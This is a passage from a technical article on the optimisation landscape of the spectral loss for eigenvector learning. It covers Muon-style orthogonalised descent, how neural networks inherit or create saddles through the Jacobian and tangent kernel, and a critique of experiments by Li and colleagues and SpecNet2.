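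The eigengap still matters when the gradient is orthogonalised. With one column, orthogonalising only rescales the gradient to length one, so the flow follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed. Under either flow, a column of length 10⁻³ that starts halfway between eigenvectors with eigenvalues 2 and 1.99 is still about 44 degrees from the first when it has nearly reached its full length.

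### Learning the eigenvalues 3 and 2

Suppose the two columns in the running example start as tiny multiples of e₁ and e₂. The table gives the time at which each eigenvalue of YYᵀ reaches half its final value. In the second row, a kick of about 10⁻³ along each eigenvector replaces any smaller starting value.

| Method | Start 10⁻³: eigenvalue 3 | Start 10⁻³: eigenvalue 2 | Start 10⁻⁶: eigenvalue 3 | Start 10⁻⁶: eigenvalue 2 |
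|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient flow | 1.24 | 1.81 | 2.39 | 3.54 |
| With a kick | about 1.2 | about 1.8 | about 1.2 | about 1.8 |
| Preconditioned, ν = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Orthogonalised | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Because the methods allow different step sizes, the order of learning and the effect of the starting point are more informative than the absolute times. For instance, if A were 100 times larger, the times for the plain method would be about 100 times shorter and those for the orthogonalised method ten times longer.

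With a small fixed ν, preconditioning keeps the order in which the two eigenvalues arrive but nearly removes the pause between them. The error-based rule instead gives ν ≈ 7.2 at the start, which makes the step almost just a shortened gradient step. From a start of 10⁻³, the two eigenvalues then arrive at times of about 9 and 11. The error-based rule therefore suits the end of a run but not the beginning.

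Orthogonalisation reverses the order in which the components are fitted. At time 1, YYᵀ is close to diag(1, 1, 0), whereas gradient flow passes near diag(3, 0, 0), the best rank-one approximation. Stopping early therefore no longer gives a good low-rank approximation.

### The cost of learning everything at once

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested whether this lost preference for low rank matters. Their linear network has seven input sources and seven outputs, each with its own layer, and one shared layer in the middle. The task is the same for every pair of source and output, but training includes only 14 of the 49 pairs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent learned a shared layer of rank about four, the dimension of the task, and generalised to the unseen pairs. Orthogonalised descent fitted the training pairs equally well, but it learned a shared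 layer of much higher effective rank and generalised poorly to the unseen pairs.

Noise can bring the old order back. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, model minibatch noise as Gaussian with a variance proportional to the loss. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the average of the orthogonalised step is roughly proportional to the gradient again. A singular value θ with target λ then follows, on a rescaled clock,

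dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

Starting from small initial values, the values 3 and 2 reach half their targets at times 1.02 and 1.25, so the larger is learned first, but without the long pauses of gradient flow. In experiments with vision and language models, smaller batches also gave representations of lower effective rank. Dragutinović and colleagues also used minibatches but did not reach the low-rank solution, perhaps because their noise was too weak.

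Muon's speed advantage is less clear in careful tests. Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, minimised ¼‖UUᵀ − M‖² for 100-by-100 matrices of rank 15 and tuned the step size separately for each method over 25 values. When all nonzero eigenvalues were equal, gradient descent reached a relative squared error of about 10⁻¹³, while Muon stopped near 10⁻⁸. When λ₁/λᵣ was 625, gradient descent failed with an error of 0.13 and Muon reached about 10⁻⁴, but AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, reached 3 × 10⁻⁷. All methods used the same rule, which lowers the step size only when progress stalls. Muon's theory requires steps that shrink geometrically, so the rule may explain part of the gap.

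## What carries over when a neural network produces the matrix

The fourth claim is that a wide network trained on the spectral loss keeps the favourable landscape of H. This holds at weights where the network can move its outputs in every direction. At other weights, the network can add critical points or flatten the ones H already has.

### The chain rule

Write the nr entries of Y as one long vector and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the network's weights θ. J has one row for each output value and one column for each weight. The loss is L(θ) = H(Y(θ)), and the chain rule gives

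∇L(θ) = Jᵀ∇H(Y)

A small step u in the weights changes the outputs by Ju. Differentiating a second time gives the curvature of L along u:

(Ju)ᵀ ∇²H(Y) (Ju) + Σₖ [∇H(Y)]ₖ · uᵀ(∇²Yₖ)u

The first term is the second derivative of H along the change in the outputs. The second comes from the nonlinearity of the network, and it vanishes wherever the gradient of H is zero.

In a network with two weights and one output, y = w₁w₂, the same output can be easy or hard for gradient descent to leave, depending on the weights that produce it. Let A be the single number 3, so that H = ½(y² − 3)². At y = 0, H has zero gradient and curvature −6. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 0) both produce this output. At (0, 1), J = (1, 0), so L also has curvature −6 along w₁. At (0, 0), J is zero, so L has zero curvature in every direction.

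### Critical points that the network inherits or creates

The gradient Jᵀ∇H is zero if ∇H is zero or if Jᵀ sends a nonzero ∇H to zero. For networks in general, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call a critical point of L pure if the network's output is a critical point of the loss among all outputs the network can produce. Otherwise the point is spurious and exists only because of how the weights produce the output.

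For example, adding a fixed bias of 1 to the small network gives y = 1 + w₁w₂. At w₁ = w₂ = 0, the output is 1 and the slope of H is −4, but J is zero, so the gradient of L is also zero. This spurious critical point is a strict saddle because the second term of the formula gives curvature −4 along the direction (1, 1). If the bias is also trained, this critical point disappears, because J then always contains an entry equal to 1.

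Trager and his co-authors prove a lemma that identifies many spurious points as saddles without computing curvature. Suppose that arbitrarily close to a critical point, other weights produce the same output but are not critical. If the point were a local minimum, these neighbours would have the same loss and would also be local minima, hence critical, contradicting the assumption. The same argument excludes a local maximum. In the example, the weights (ε, 0) also give the output 1, but the gradient there is not zero.

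Spurious points are not always so harmless. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024) use the cube of a number as an example of a map that distorts a landscape. If y = 1 + w³, then w = 0 is again a spurious critical point, but the curvature there is zero. Gradient flow that starts anywhere between w = −1 and w = 0 converges to w = 0, where the loss is 2. The bad starts now fill an interval, so a random start can fail with positive probability.

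A network that cannot produce every Y also has a different set of pure points from H. In the running example, A = diag(3, 2, 1) and r = 2, suppose that the second data point has the input zero. A network without biases, whose activation function (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies) is zero at zero, then gives this point the output zero at any width. Its lowest loss comes from fitting the other two points, which gives the Y with columns √3e₁ and e₃. This Y is a strict saddle of H, but its only escape direction changes the second row, which the network keeps at zero, so the saddle of H becomes the global minimum of L.

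### Where the network adds nothing

These problems all disappear at weights where J has full row rank, which means that some small change of the weights produces any desired small change of the outputs. The proof has two steps:

1. If J has full row rank, Jᵀ sends only the zero vector to zero. So ∇L = 0 exactly when ∇H = 0, and the network adds no critical points.
2. At a critical point the second term of the curvature formula is therefore zero. If D is an escape direction of H, some u satisfies Ju = D, and the second derivative of L along u equals that of H along D, which is negative. Strict saddles stay strict.

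The landscape result for H then implies that every critical point of L where J has full row rank is a global minimum or a strict saddle. If the activation is twice continuously differentiable, so is L, and Musat and Boumal's theorem on avoiding strict saddles applies. So, with probability one, if gradient descent from a random start converges to a point where J has full row rank, that point is a global minimum. This does not prove that gradient descent converges or that J has full row rank at the limit.

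Levin and his co-authors have a general theory of such maps, which they call lifts. In their theory, critical points carry over if the range of J contains every direction in which the set of possible outputs extends. When the network can produce any Y, this is the full-row-rank condition. If the condition fails at some weights, there is a linear loss for which those weights are critical although their output is not. A particular loss such as H may still behave well there, but a proof would have to use the structure of H.

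For any smooth loss of YYᵀ, if Y is a critical point with no direction of negative curvature, then YYᵀ is stationary among matrices of rank at most r. The fill rule for empty columns is a special case of this result, but the swap rule is not, because it depends on the squared error. The result still holds when a network with a full-rank J produces Y.

Levin and colleagues also cite a proof that neural networks with any nonconstant Lipschitz activation lack the property that would stop them creating local minima. This result need not apply to the spectral loss, because it concerns the network as a function of all possible inputs, whereas H depends only on the network's outputs at n data points. If J has full row rank at some weights, small changes to the weights can produce every nearby Y, so the network creates no bad local minimum there.

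### Counting weights against outputs

J can have full row rank only if the network has at least nr weights. A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and r outputs has m(d + r) weights, excluding biases. For 1,000 data points, 100 inputs and 10 outputs, Y has 10,000 entries, so the hidden layer needs at least 91 neurons to have that many weights.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that J has full rank. If the activation is linear, the network computes Y = XB, where X is the 1,000-by-100 input matrix and B has only 1,000 entries, so J has rank at most 1,000 at any width. A nonlinear hidden layer removes this limit. Let Φ be the n-by-m matrix of hidden-neuron values, so that Y = ΦW for output weights W. If Φ has rank n, changing W alone can produce any change in Y. Rank n requires at least as many neurons as data points, here 1,000. With that many neurons, common nonlinear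 activations and inputs in general position, almost all hidden weights give Φ full rank.

So width does help, but a network that meets the condition has at least nr weights, as many numbers as it takes to store Y directly. The theorem therefore cannot apply to a network that saves memory. In contrastive learning, the matrix has a row for every possible altered image, and no network comes close to meeting the condition. The theorem is most useful for small data sets, where an eigensolver would also work. Gradient descent may still succeed on a smaller network, but the landscape of H alone cannot explain why.

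### The tangent kernel

Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity −Jᵀ∇H, and the outputs move with J times this velocity:

dY/dt = −JJᵀ∇H(Y) = −K∇H(Y)

The nr-by-nr matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. In the ambient problem K is the identity. For a network, K determines how a gradient at one data point changes the outputs at all the others. K is positive definite exactly when J has full row rank.

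Close to a saddle, let M be the matrix of second derivatives of H there and z the small displacement of the outputs. Then

dz/dt = −KMz

The matrix KM has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix K^½MK^½. If K is positive definite, this symmetric matrix has as many negative, zero and positive eigenvalues as M, by Sylvester's law of inertia, so the number of escape directions does not change. By Ostrowski's theorem, each eigenvalue of M is multiplied by a number between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of K.

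The saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃ has escape rate 2 when the matrix is optimised directly. If a network produces the matrix and the eigenvalues of K lie between 0.1 and 10, the escape rate lies between 0.2 and 20. A deviation of 10⁻⁴ then takes between 0.5 and 46 units of time to grow to order 1, compared with 4.6 without a network. In a network with 1,000 weights, this saddle has one direction of negative curvature, four of positive curvature and 995 of zero curvature, 994 of which leave all six outputs unchanged to first order. The eigengap also matters near the optimum, where the slowest convergence rate is at least 2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) times the smallest eigenvalue of K.

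The kernel also changes the route that gradient descent takes. For H, the column space of Y evolves by subspace iteration, which is why a run from a small start bypasses most of the saddles. The equation behind this fails unless K is a multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose K is diagonal and the outputs for the third data point respond five times as fast as the others. From a small start, the components along e₁, e₂ and e₃ then grow at rates 6, 4 and 10, instead of 6, 4 and 2. If the columns start at 10⁻³e₁ and 10⁻³(e₂ + e₃), the eigenvalue 2 appears at about time 1.8 without the kernel. With the kernel, the second column first grows to full size along e₃, the run pauses at the saddle with loss 2, and the eigenvalue 2 appears at about time 2.8. The saddle is still strict and the run still leaves it, but without the kernel the run would have missed it.

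### Why the proofs for wide networks do not transfer

There are rigorous proofs that gradient descent on a very wide network reaches a global minimum. In an early and influential one, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, train the first layer of a two-layer network to fit n given labels under the squared error. The activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With u for the vector of predictions and y for the labels, gradient flow gives

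du/dt = K(y − u)

The proof is a loop:

1. At a random start, K is close to a fixed matrix whose smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive, provided that no two inputs are parallel.
2. As long as K stays close to its starting value, the squared error falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t).
3. Each neuron's weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) times the length of the error vector. Because the error shrinks exponentially, the total distance is at most of order √(n/m)/λ₀ times the initial error.
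4. If m is large enough, this distance is so small that K does stay close to its starting value.

The required width is of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For n = 1,000 data points, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Du and his co-authors used the simplest estimates and expected others to improve the bound.

With H in place of the squared error, the second step of the loop fails. The squared error ½‖u − y‖² is convex in the outputs, and the squared length of its gradient is twice the loss, so the gradient is large whenever the loss is. At a saddle of H, the gradient is zero even though the loss exceeds its minimum by at least ½(λᵣ² − λᵣ₊₁²). Exponential decay therefore does not hold from the start, and the outputs may have to pass several saddles. The weights barely move near a saddle, but the proof uses the decay of the loss to bound their movement, so that bound no longer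 holds. Li and colleagues say the non-convexity in Y makes this problem harder than those usually studied for wide networks.

A different proof exists for Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, meaning that it trains on unlabelled data. Like contrastive learning, it uses pairs of altered images, but it has no negative pairs. In its simplified form it minimises ‖C − I‖², which, like H, is of degree four in the outputs. Here C is the r-by-r matrix of average products between the outputs for the two images of a pair. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* (Fleissner, Anil and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) proves that, for two-layer networks with a smooth, bounded activation, K stays nearly constant until the loss is as small as desired. The proof first bounds the speed of the weights up to any fixed time T, whatever the width, and then shows that some T is long enough for convergence.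 The change in K is then of order 1/√m.

Their theorem requires K to be positive definite at the start and the starting loss to be below 1. The second condition keeps the run from reaching any saddle. At a critical point with respect to the outputs, the eigenvalues of C are all 0 or 1 and the loss is the number of zeros, so every critical point that is not a global minimum has a loss of at least 1. The corresponding condition for H would be a starting loss below that of the lowest saddle, which is 2 in the running example. With nearly equal eigenvalues, such a start would already have to be almost optimal.

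Fleissner and colleagues think the condition on the loss is probably unnecessary, and their experiments converge without it. A version of their argument should handle saddles for H. If K is constant and positive definite, the flow of the outputs has the same critical points and escape directions as H, so from almost every starting Y it comes close to a global minimum in finite time. The random starting outputs of a wide network have almost the same distribution at every large width, so for any required probability below one, a single time T should be long enough for the flow to get close at all large widths. This is only a sketch, and the guarantee would be weak because T grows when the start is near a saddle or the eigengap is small, and the constants in this kind of proof can grow exponentially with T.

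### When the kernel stays constant

Whether K stays constant depends on the loss as well as the width. According to Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, earlier proofs that K stays constant until convergence cover only particular losses, such as squared and logistic loss, and proofs for general losses cover only a few gradient steps. Several papers on self-supervised learning had assumed a constant kernel without proof.

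Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024) showed in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels* that whether this approximation holds can depend on how the contrastive loss measures similarity between outputs.

**Dot product.** They give an example with a linear activation in which K diverges within a time of ln m, where m is the width. The loss is linear in the similarities, which amounts to minimising −sc² for a slope c of the network and a positive constant s. With no term to limit it, c grows exponentially and reaches order √m in a time proportional to ln m, by which point the weights have moved by as much as their own size. This example does not cover H, which also uses dot products but has a quartic term that keeps the outputs bounded.

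The cosine-similarity loss divides each dot product by the lengths of the two outputs, plus a small constant. This keeps the gradients bounded, and K changes by at most order m^(−1/6)(ln m)³ over the first m^(1/6) steps. For a million neurons, that covers ten steps and the bound is about 260 times an unspecified constant, so it is of little use at practical widths. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the change shrank roughly like 1/√m. They leave open whether K stays constant until convergence.

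The sampled form of the spectral contrastive loss can have the same problem as the dot-product example. Esser and colleagues write it with a repulsion term that leaves out pairs from the same image, and they warn that it can diverge to minus infinity. Suppose one image and its altered copy share an output of size c, while all the others have output zero. The repulsion term is then zero, and with N images the loss is −2c²/N, which decreases without limit as c grows. The full matrix loss H includes the same-image pairs and never falls below zero.

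### Saddles with all weights near zero

A deep network has a critical point where all its weights are zero, and training from very small weights starts near it. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how long gradient flow takes to leave. Their network has a single output and a smooth activation that passes through the origin with positive slope, and it is trained to minimise the squared error against a target. The first q layers start at a small scale ε and the others at scale 1. They assume that the input and the target are correlated.

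In the proof, the small layers grow together. For a linear activation, gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers exactly constant. For a smooth activation σ, the difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), which for tanh is about −⅔z³ near zero and therefore negligible there. The network then behaves like a chain of q equal small weights. Up to a constant factor, the escape time depends on q, not on the total depth. Simulations matched the predicted dependence on ε after one constant was fitted for each q.

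This result does not cover the spectral loss, which should be slower to escape. Near zero, a squared error against a target falls in proportion to the output, whereas H falls in proportion to its square. For a chain of q equal weights w with output y = w^q and eigenvalue λ, gradient flow on H gives

dw/dt ≈ 2λw^(2q−1)

as long as w is small. The escape times then depend on ε as follows:

| Number of small layers | Squared error against a target | Spectral loss, chain of single numbers |
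|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent of ε | ln(1/ε) |
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | ε⁻² |
| 3 | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻⁴ |

With λ = 3 and ε = 0.01, the time for the spectral loss is 0.8 with one small layer, about 830 with two and about 4 million with three. For flatness, each layer counts as two factors in the spectral loss, because YYᵀ contains it twice. Even a two-layer network therefore has a flat critical point at zero, although H has strictly negative curvature at Y = 0. The theorem about random starts does not apply there. Training avoids the delay if at most one layer starts small.

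### Two neurons that first act as one

Networks can also create saddles far from zero. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that adds two ReLU neurons and is trained to reproduce another network of the same form. The target's weight vectors have length one and are at most 90 degrees apart, and the inputs are Gaussian. The squared error is convex in the network's output, so the saddles come from the network alone. Every critical point with both trained weight vectors nonzero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

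From a small start, both neurons turn towards the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂, and the run approaches a saddle where the two neurons are equal. When v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the steepest escape direction there, with curvature about −0.6, separates the neurons within the plane of v₁ and v₂. The time to separate grows logarithmically with the number of input dimensions d. For suitable small Gaussian starts, it grows as about ½ ln d, so going from 100 to 10,000 dimensions adds 2.3 units of time. Gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every start.

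This saddle resembles a Y with two identical columns, which gradient descent on H also cannot separate. But the result is about two neurons and a target that two neurons can reproduce exactly, so it doesn't extend to wide networks or to the spectral loss.

### ReLU is not smooth

The chain-rule argument assumes that the outputs are smooth functions of the weights, but the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so J jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off for some data point. The formulas for gradient and curvature hold between these jumps, but the theorems about avoiding strict saddles require continuous second derivatives everywhere. In the two-neuron problem, averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths the loss wherever both weight vectors are nonzero, but averaging over a finite data set does not. Fleissner and colleagues extend their theorem to ReLU by setting its slope at zero to 0,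 which they admit is not entirely rigorous.

ReLU also creates bad critical points that fill a region of positive volume. If every neuron in a hidden layer is off for every data point, and the output layer has no bias, then Y is zero and stays zero under all small changes of the weights. L is constant there, so gradient descent never leaves, although H falls steeply away from Y = 0. A wide layer is very unlikely to start in this state. For any one nonzero input, a first-layer neuron with Gaussian weights and no bias is off with probability ½, so all m neurons are off for the whole data set with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. For 100 neurons, this is less than 10⁻³⁰.

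## Training the matrix and training a network, compared by experiment

Whether gradient descent minimises H when a network produces Y is still an open question, so most of the evidence comes from training runs. In the most direct comparison, Li and colleagues minimised the same loss once over the weights of a network and once over a free matrix Y, and plotted the results side by side. They call a network trained on this loss a spectral neural network.

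Other methods also train networks to output eigenvectors. An Eigensolver net computes the eigenvectors with a standard eigensolver and then fits a network to them. This works for any symmetric matrix, but it still requires the computationally intensive eigendecomposition. SpectralNet, from 2018, minimises a different function under the constraint that the output columns are perpendicular, which is hard to enforce on minibatches.

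### How accurate the outputs have to be

Training can only find the optimum if the network can represent it closely enough. Li and colleagues work out how closely for the graph matrix of spectral clustering, with connection radius τ and data on a smooth m-dimensional surface. The k-th eigenvalue of A is then about

1 + a − cωₖτ²

where c is a constant and ωₖ is the k-th smallest eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the equivalent of the graph Laplacian for a smooth surface. The excess loss of the lowest saddle, ½(λᵣ² − λᵣ₊₁²), is therefore about

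(1 + a)c(ωᵣ₊₁ − ωᵣ)τ²

An error of size e in Y can raise the loss by up to about 2λ₁e². If e is of order τ, this increase can be as large as the gap between the loss at the saddle and the minimum. A network with such an error may then have a higher loss than one that outputs the saddle, so minimising the loss could lead to the wrong eigenvectors. To avoid this, the error has to be well below τ. The saddles are not within order τ of Y*, as noted earlier, but this argument depends only on the difference in loss.

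The obvious construction, a network that approximates the smooth eigenfunctions of the surface, is not accurate enough. The eigenvectors of the graph differ from these eigenfunctions by order τ, so the error on the data is of order τ however large the network is.

### How large the network has to be

Li and colleagues approximate the eigenvectors themselves instead, in three steps:

1. **Smoothness.** With high probability, the values of a leading eigenvector at two data points differ by at most L times the distance between the points plus τ². Here L is a constant and the eigenvector is scaled so that its entries are of order 1. The explicit estimates in earlier work had τ in place of τ².
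2. **Extension.** Choose data points at least τ²/2 apart, so that every other data point is within τ² of a chosen one. Between chosen points, τ² is at most twice the distance, so the values differ by at most 3L times the distance. By the McShane–Whitney theorem, some function on the whole surface matches these values and satisfies the same bound. At every data point it is within 5Lτ² of the eigenvector.
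3. **Approximation.** A known theorem gives a ReLU network that approximates any such function to within a chosen error ε.

Stacking r of these networks gives one whose output satisfies

‖Y_θ − Y*‖ ≤ C√r(ε + τ²)

where C depends on the surface, the distribution of the data and r. If d is the number of input variables, the bounds on its size are:

| Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Depth | C(ln(1/ε) + ln d) |
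| Width | C(ε⁻ᵐ + d) |
| Nonzero weights | Cr(ε⁻ᵐ ln(1/ε) + d ln(1/ε) + d ln d) |

The theorem calls the last quantity the number of neurons, but the definition behind it counts nonzero weights and biases.

The network width depends much more on the dimension of the surface than on the number of input variables. For images with 784 pixels on a two-dimensional surface, ε = 0.01 gives a width of about 10,800 times C. On a ten-dimensional surface, ε⁻ᵐ alone would be 10²⁰. On points outside the data set, the same network approximates the eigenfunctions with an error of order ε + τ.

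Much smaller networks can reproduce Y* exactly. Li and colleagues cite a result that a ReLU network with on the order of √n neurons can fit any n values, but this result doesn't limit the size of the weights or guarantee anything about new points.

### The network with the lowest loss

These bounds show that a good network exists, but training minimises the loss and might lead to a different one. Li and colleagues therefore study the network with the lowest loss among all those of a given size. They assume that ωᵣ < ωᵣ₊₁ and set ε = δτ for a small constant δ, which gives a width of C((δτ)⁻ᵐ + d) and a depth of C(ln(1/(δτ)) + ln d). The good network from the construction is in this class, and its loss exceeds the minimum of H by at most order τ²(δ + τ)². The same bound therefore holds for the network with the lowest loss. For small δ and τ, the bound is less than the excess loss of any saddle,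 so the output of the lowest-loss network can't be a saddle.

Their theorem then bounds the distance from the optimum, up to rotation, by Cτ(δ + τ). This rate is too good because the proof counts one term twice. In the running example, A = diag(3, 2, 1) with r = 2, changing the second column of Y from √2e₂ to √2e₂ + se₃ raises ‖YYᵀ − A‖² by 2s² + s⁴, but the expression in the proof gives 6s² + s⁴. The error matters when the eigengap is small, because a tilt towards vᵣ₊₁ then raises the loss very little.

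A weaker bound does hold. Let P be the projection onto the column space of Y. The total weight that P gives to eigenvectors outside the top r is at most

(‖YYᵀ − A‖² − ‖Y*Y*ᵀ − A‖²) / (λᵣ² − λᵣ₊₁²)

The numerator is of order τ²(δ + τ)² and the denominator of order τ², so the distance from the optimum is of order δ + τ. This distance still goes to zero as the data and the network grow, though more slowly, so the conclusion holds.

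Li and colleagues add that the output of a large enough network lies in the convex region around [Y*]. The radius of that region is of order τ², and adding neurons cannot bring either bound below this order. A network large enough to reproduce Y* exactly would satisfy the claim.

The networks in this theorem can also be too small for the landscape argument of the previous section, which requires the Jacobian J to have full row rank and hence at least nr weights. The theorem requires n to be much larger than τ^(−(m+4)), while the number of nonzero weights is of order τ⁻ᵐ for fixed δ, up to logarithms. At τ = 0.1, the network has about 10,000 times as many outputs as nonzero weights, up to constants. Minimising the loss over such networks gives the correct eigenvectors, but we don't know that gradient descent reaches the minimum.

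### One hundred images, with and without a network

The experiment uses 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A is their Gram matrix, in which entry (i, j) is the dot product of images i and j. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, or ten per image, which is wide enough for J to have full row rank.

Li and colleagues choose where each run begins:

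- **Near a saddle.** They pick a saddle of H at random and pretrain the network for 10,000 steps to output it.
- **Near the optimum.** They pretrain the network towards the optimal Y in the same way, but for only 1,250 steps.

They then train the network on the true loss for 10,000 steps, and in the matrix problem they train Y directly for 5,000 steps. All runs use full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate that starts at 3×10⁻⁶ and decays along a cosine curve. They plot the same three curves for both problems. The right-hand column shows the theory's predictions for Y.

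| Start | Curve | Prediction for the matrix problem |
|---|---|---|
| Near the optimum | Norm of the gradient | Falls from the beginning |
| Near a saddle | Norm of the gradient | Starts small, rises as Y leaves the saddle, then falls |
| Near a saddle | Distance to the optimal solution | Hardly changes at first, then falls |

For the network, the first two curves show the sum of the gradient norms, and the third replaces Y with the network's outputs. Li and colleagues report that the network and the matrix behave qualitatively alike. They say the runs illustrate the regions in their landscape theorem, with small gradients near the saddle and large ones on the way to the convex region around the optimum.

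Li and colleagues have varied in how strongly they interpret these experiments. Their 2023 preprint says the experiments suggest that a properly overparameterised network inherits properties of the landscape of H. *The Optimization Landscape of Spectral Neural Network* (Li et al., 2024), a workshop version, says the experiments show this. The 2026 journal version returns to "suggesting" and calls the theoretical question quite challenging.

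### Why the comparison is weak evidence

The more careful wording is right because a benign landscape is a property of all critical points, and these plots follow only a few runs on one small matrix. The network is also in the regime where the chain-rule argument already predicts agreement, apart from the non-smoothness of ReLU. The experiment is therefore a useful check of that argument, but it doesn't show what happens in narrower networks.

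A saddle picked at random is also likely to be easy to escape. Suppose that r = 10 and that every set of ten of the 100 eigenvectors is equally likely. Then the saddle lacks the leading eigenvector with probability 90%, which gives it a very steep escape direction. The slow saddles differ from the optimum by one eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is nearly the same as that of the one it replaces. Only 900 of the 17 trillion possible sets differ from the top ten by a single eigenvector, nearly tied or not, so random picks will almost never include a slow saddle.

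The decaying learning rate makes the curves harder to interpret. Convergence is expected to be exponential with a constant step, but in the plots it is slower than exponential, which Li and colleagues attribute to the shrinking steps. If the cosine schedule ends at zero, the last quarter of the steps contributes only 2.5% of the total step length, so every curve flattens at the end regardless of the loss landscape.

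The schedule also limits how small an eigengap a run can resolve. The 5,000 steps on Y amount to about 0.015 units of time in the gradient flow on H. In that time, the slowest-decaying error near the optimum shrinks by a factor of exp(0.03g), where g is the eigengap, so a tenfold reduction needs a gap of about 77. A gap of that size is possible because the Gram matrix is not normalised and its eigenvalues can be large, but the paper reports neither the gap nor r.

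A stronger test would start the network from ordinary random weights, use many seeds and a constant step size, and compare the final loss with the minimum from an eigensolver. It would also vary the width. For 100 images and r = 10, a network with one hidden neuron has 794 weights for 1,000 output values, so J cannot have full row rank. With 100 neurons or more, the output weights alone can give J full row rank. If training succeeds because of full rank, failures should appear between these two widths. Varying the eigengap g would show whether the network slows down in proportion to 1/g, as Y does.

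### A sphere and a dumbbell

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trained network gives the right eigenfunctions. They sampled 8,196 points uniformly on a sphere, connected nearby points, and trained a network with 40,960 hidden neurons to find the first four eigenfunctions. They then compared its outputs, up to a change of basis, with the spherical harmonics, the known eigenfunctions of the sphere. The mean squared errors were:

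| Method | Points | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The training points | 0.0191 |
| Eigensolver | The same points | 0.0295 |
| Network | 8,196 new points | 0.0169 |

The network was no less accurate on new points than on the training points. More surprisingly, it had a lower error than the eigensolver on the training points. The eigensolver returns the exact optimum of H for this graph, with an error of 0.0295, so the network's lower error means that it did not reach that optimum. It probably returned a smoother function, which is closer to the true eigenfunctions than the eigenvectors of a random graph are. The sphere test therefore supports the method, but it isn't evidence that gradient descent minimised H.

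The test was favourable in other ways. The eigenvalues of the sphere are 0 once, 2 three times and 6 five times, so r = 4 falls exactly at the gap between 2 and 6. The network was also large, with about 287,000 weights excluding biases. The four eigenvectors have fewer than 33,000 entries, so the network saved no memory compared with storing them.

The other test used 8,096 points on a dumbbell, a surface with two bulbs joined by a narrow neck, where the natural split into two clusters is at the neck. Li and colleagues trained the network on the graph matrix and applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to its outputs. After 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), which took 192 seconds, 98.82% of the points were in the right cluster. After 250,000 epochs and 4,614 seconds, 99.89% were, a difference of about 87 points. Clustering needs only a rough version of the eigenvector that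 changes sign at the neck, so this test is easier than recovering the eigenfunctions accurately.

They also found that the output columns were almost perpendicular, with an average squared cosine similarity of about 10⁻⁷. They expected this because they had concluded that all critical points of H have perpendicular columns, but that is true only for a suitable rotation of each point. In the running example, rotating the optimum by 45 degrees gives columns with a squared cosine of 0.04. In the graph application, the leading eigenvalues are nearly equal, so every rotation of the optimum has nearly perpendicular columns. The measurement therefore fits the theory but doesn't show that the network separated the eigenvectors.

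### SpecNet2 and the same loss in other variables

Four years before the journal version, Chen, Li and Cheng (2022), in *SpecNet2*, had trained networks on almost the same loss, from random starts and with repeated runs. With W for the graph weights and D for the degrees, as before, their loss is

f(Y) = (1/n²) tr(−2YᵀWY + (1/n²)YᵀDYYᵀDY)

Write X = D^(½)Y/n and M = D^(−½)WD^(−½). The loss then becomes

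f(Y) = ‖XXᵀ − M‖² − ‖M‖²

which is 2H(X) minus a constant, with M in place of A. HaoChen and colleagues used the same device for the contrastive loss when they multiplied each row by the square root of its weight. Chen and colleagues prove that every local minimum is global, using the same swaps and fills as for H. They need M to have at least r positive eigenvalues and an eigengap, but they don't shift M to make it positive definite. They remove the leading eigenvector, which is constant over the data and carries no information, by subtracting its term from W.

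They also prove convergence for Y when each step updates only one batch of rows, in a fixed order. If the step size is small enough, the rows stay within a fixed bound, and almost every start within that bound leads to a global minimum. The proof applies the theorem about avoiding saddles to one complete pass through the batches. The permitted step size shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², so the result gives little information about the speed of convergence. Chen and colleagues say that a guarantee for the network needs further analysis.

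### Where the matrix succeeds and the network fails

SpecNet2 was a response to SpectralNet, which Chen and colleagues call SpecNet1. SpecNet1 minimises tr(Yᵀ(I − M)Y)/n under the constraint YᵀY = nI, which it enforces with an extra layer that makes the outputs perpendicular. They trained both methods with three ways of computing the gradient for a batch:

- **Local** uses only the weights between points in the batch, so it misses most connections in a sparse graph.
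- **Full** uses the connections of the batch to all the data and recomputes every output at every step.
- **Neighbour** uses the connections of the batch to its neighbours and keeps a stored copy of the quantities that involve all the data.

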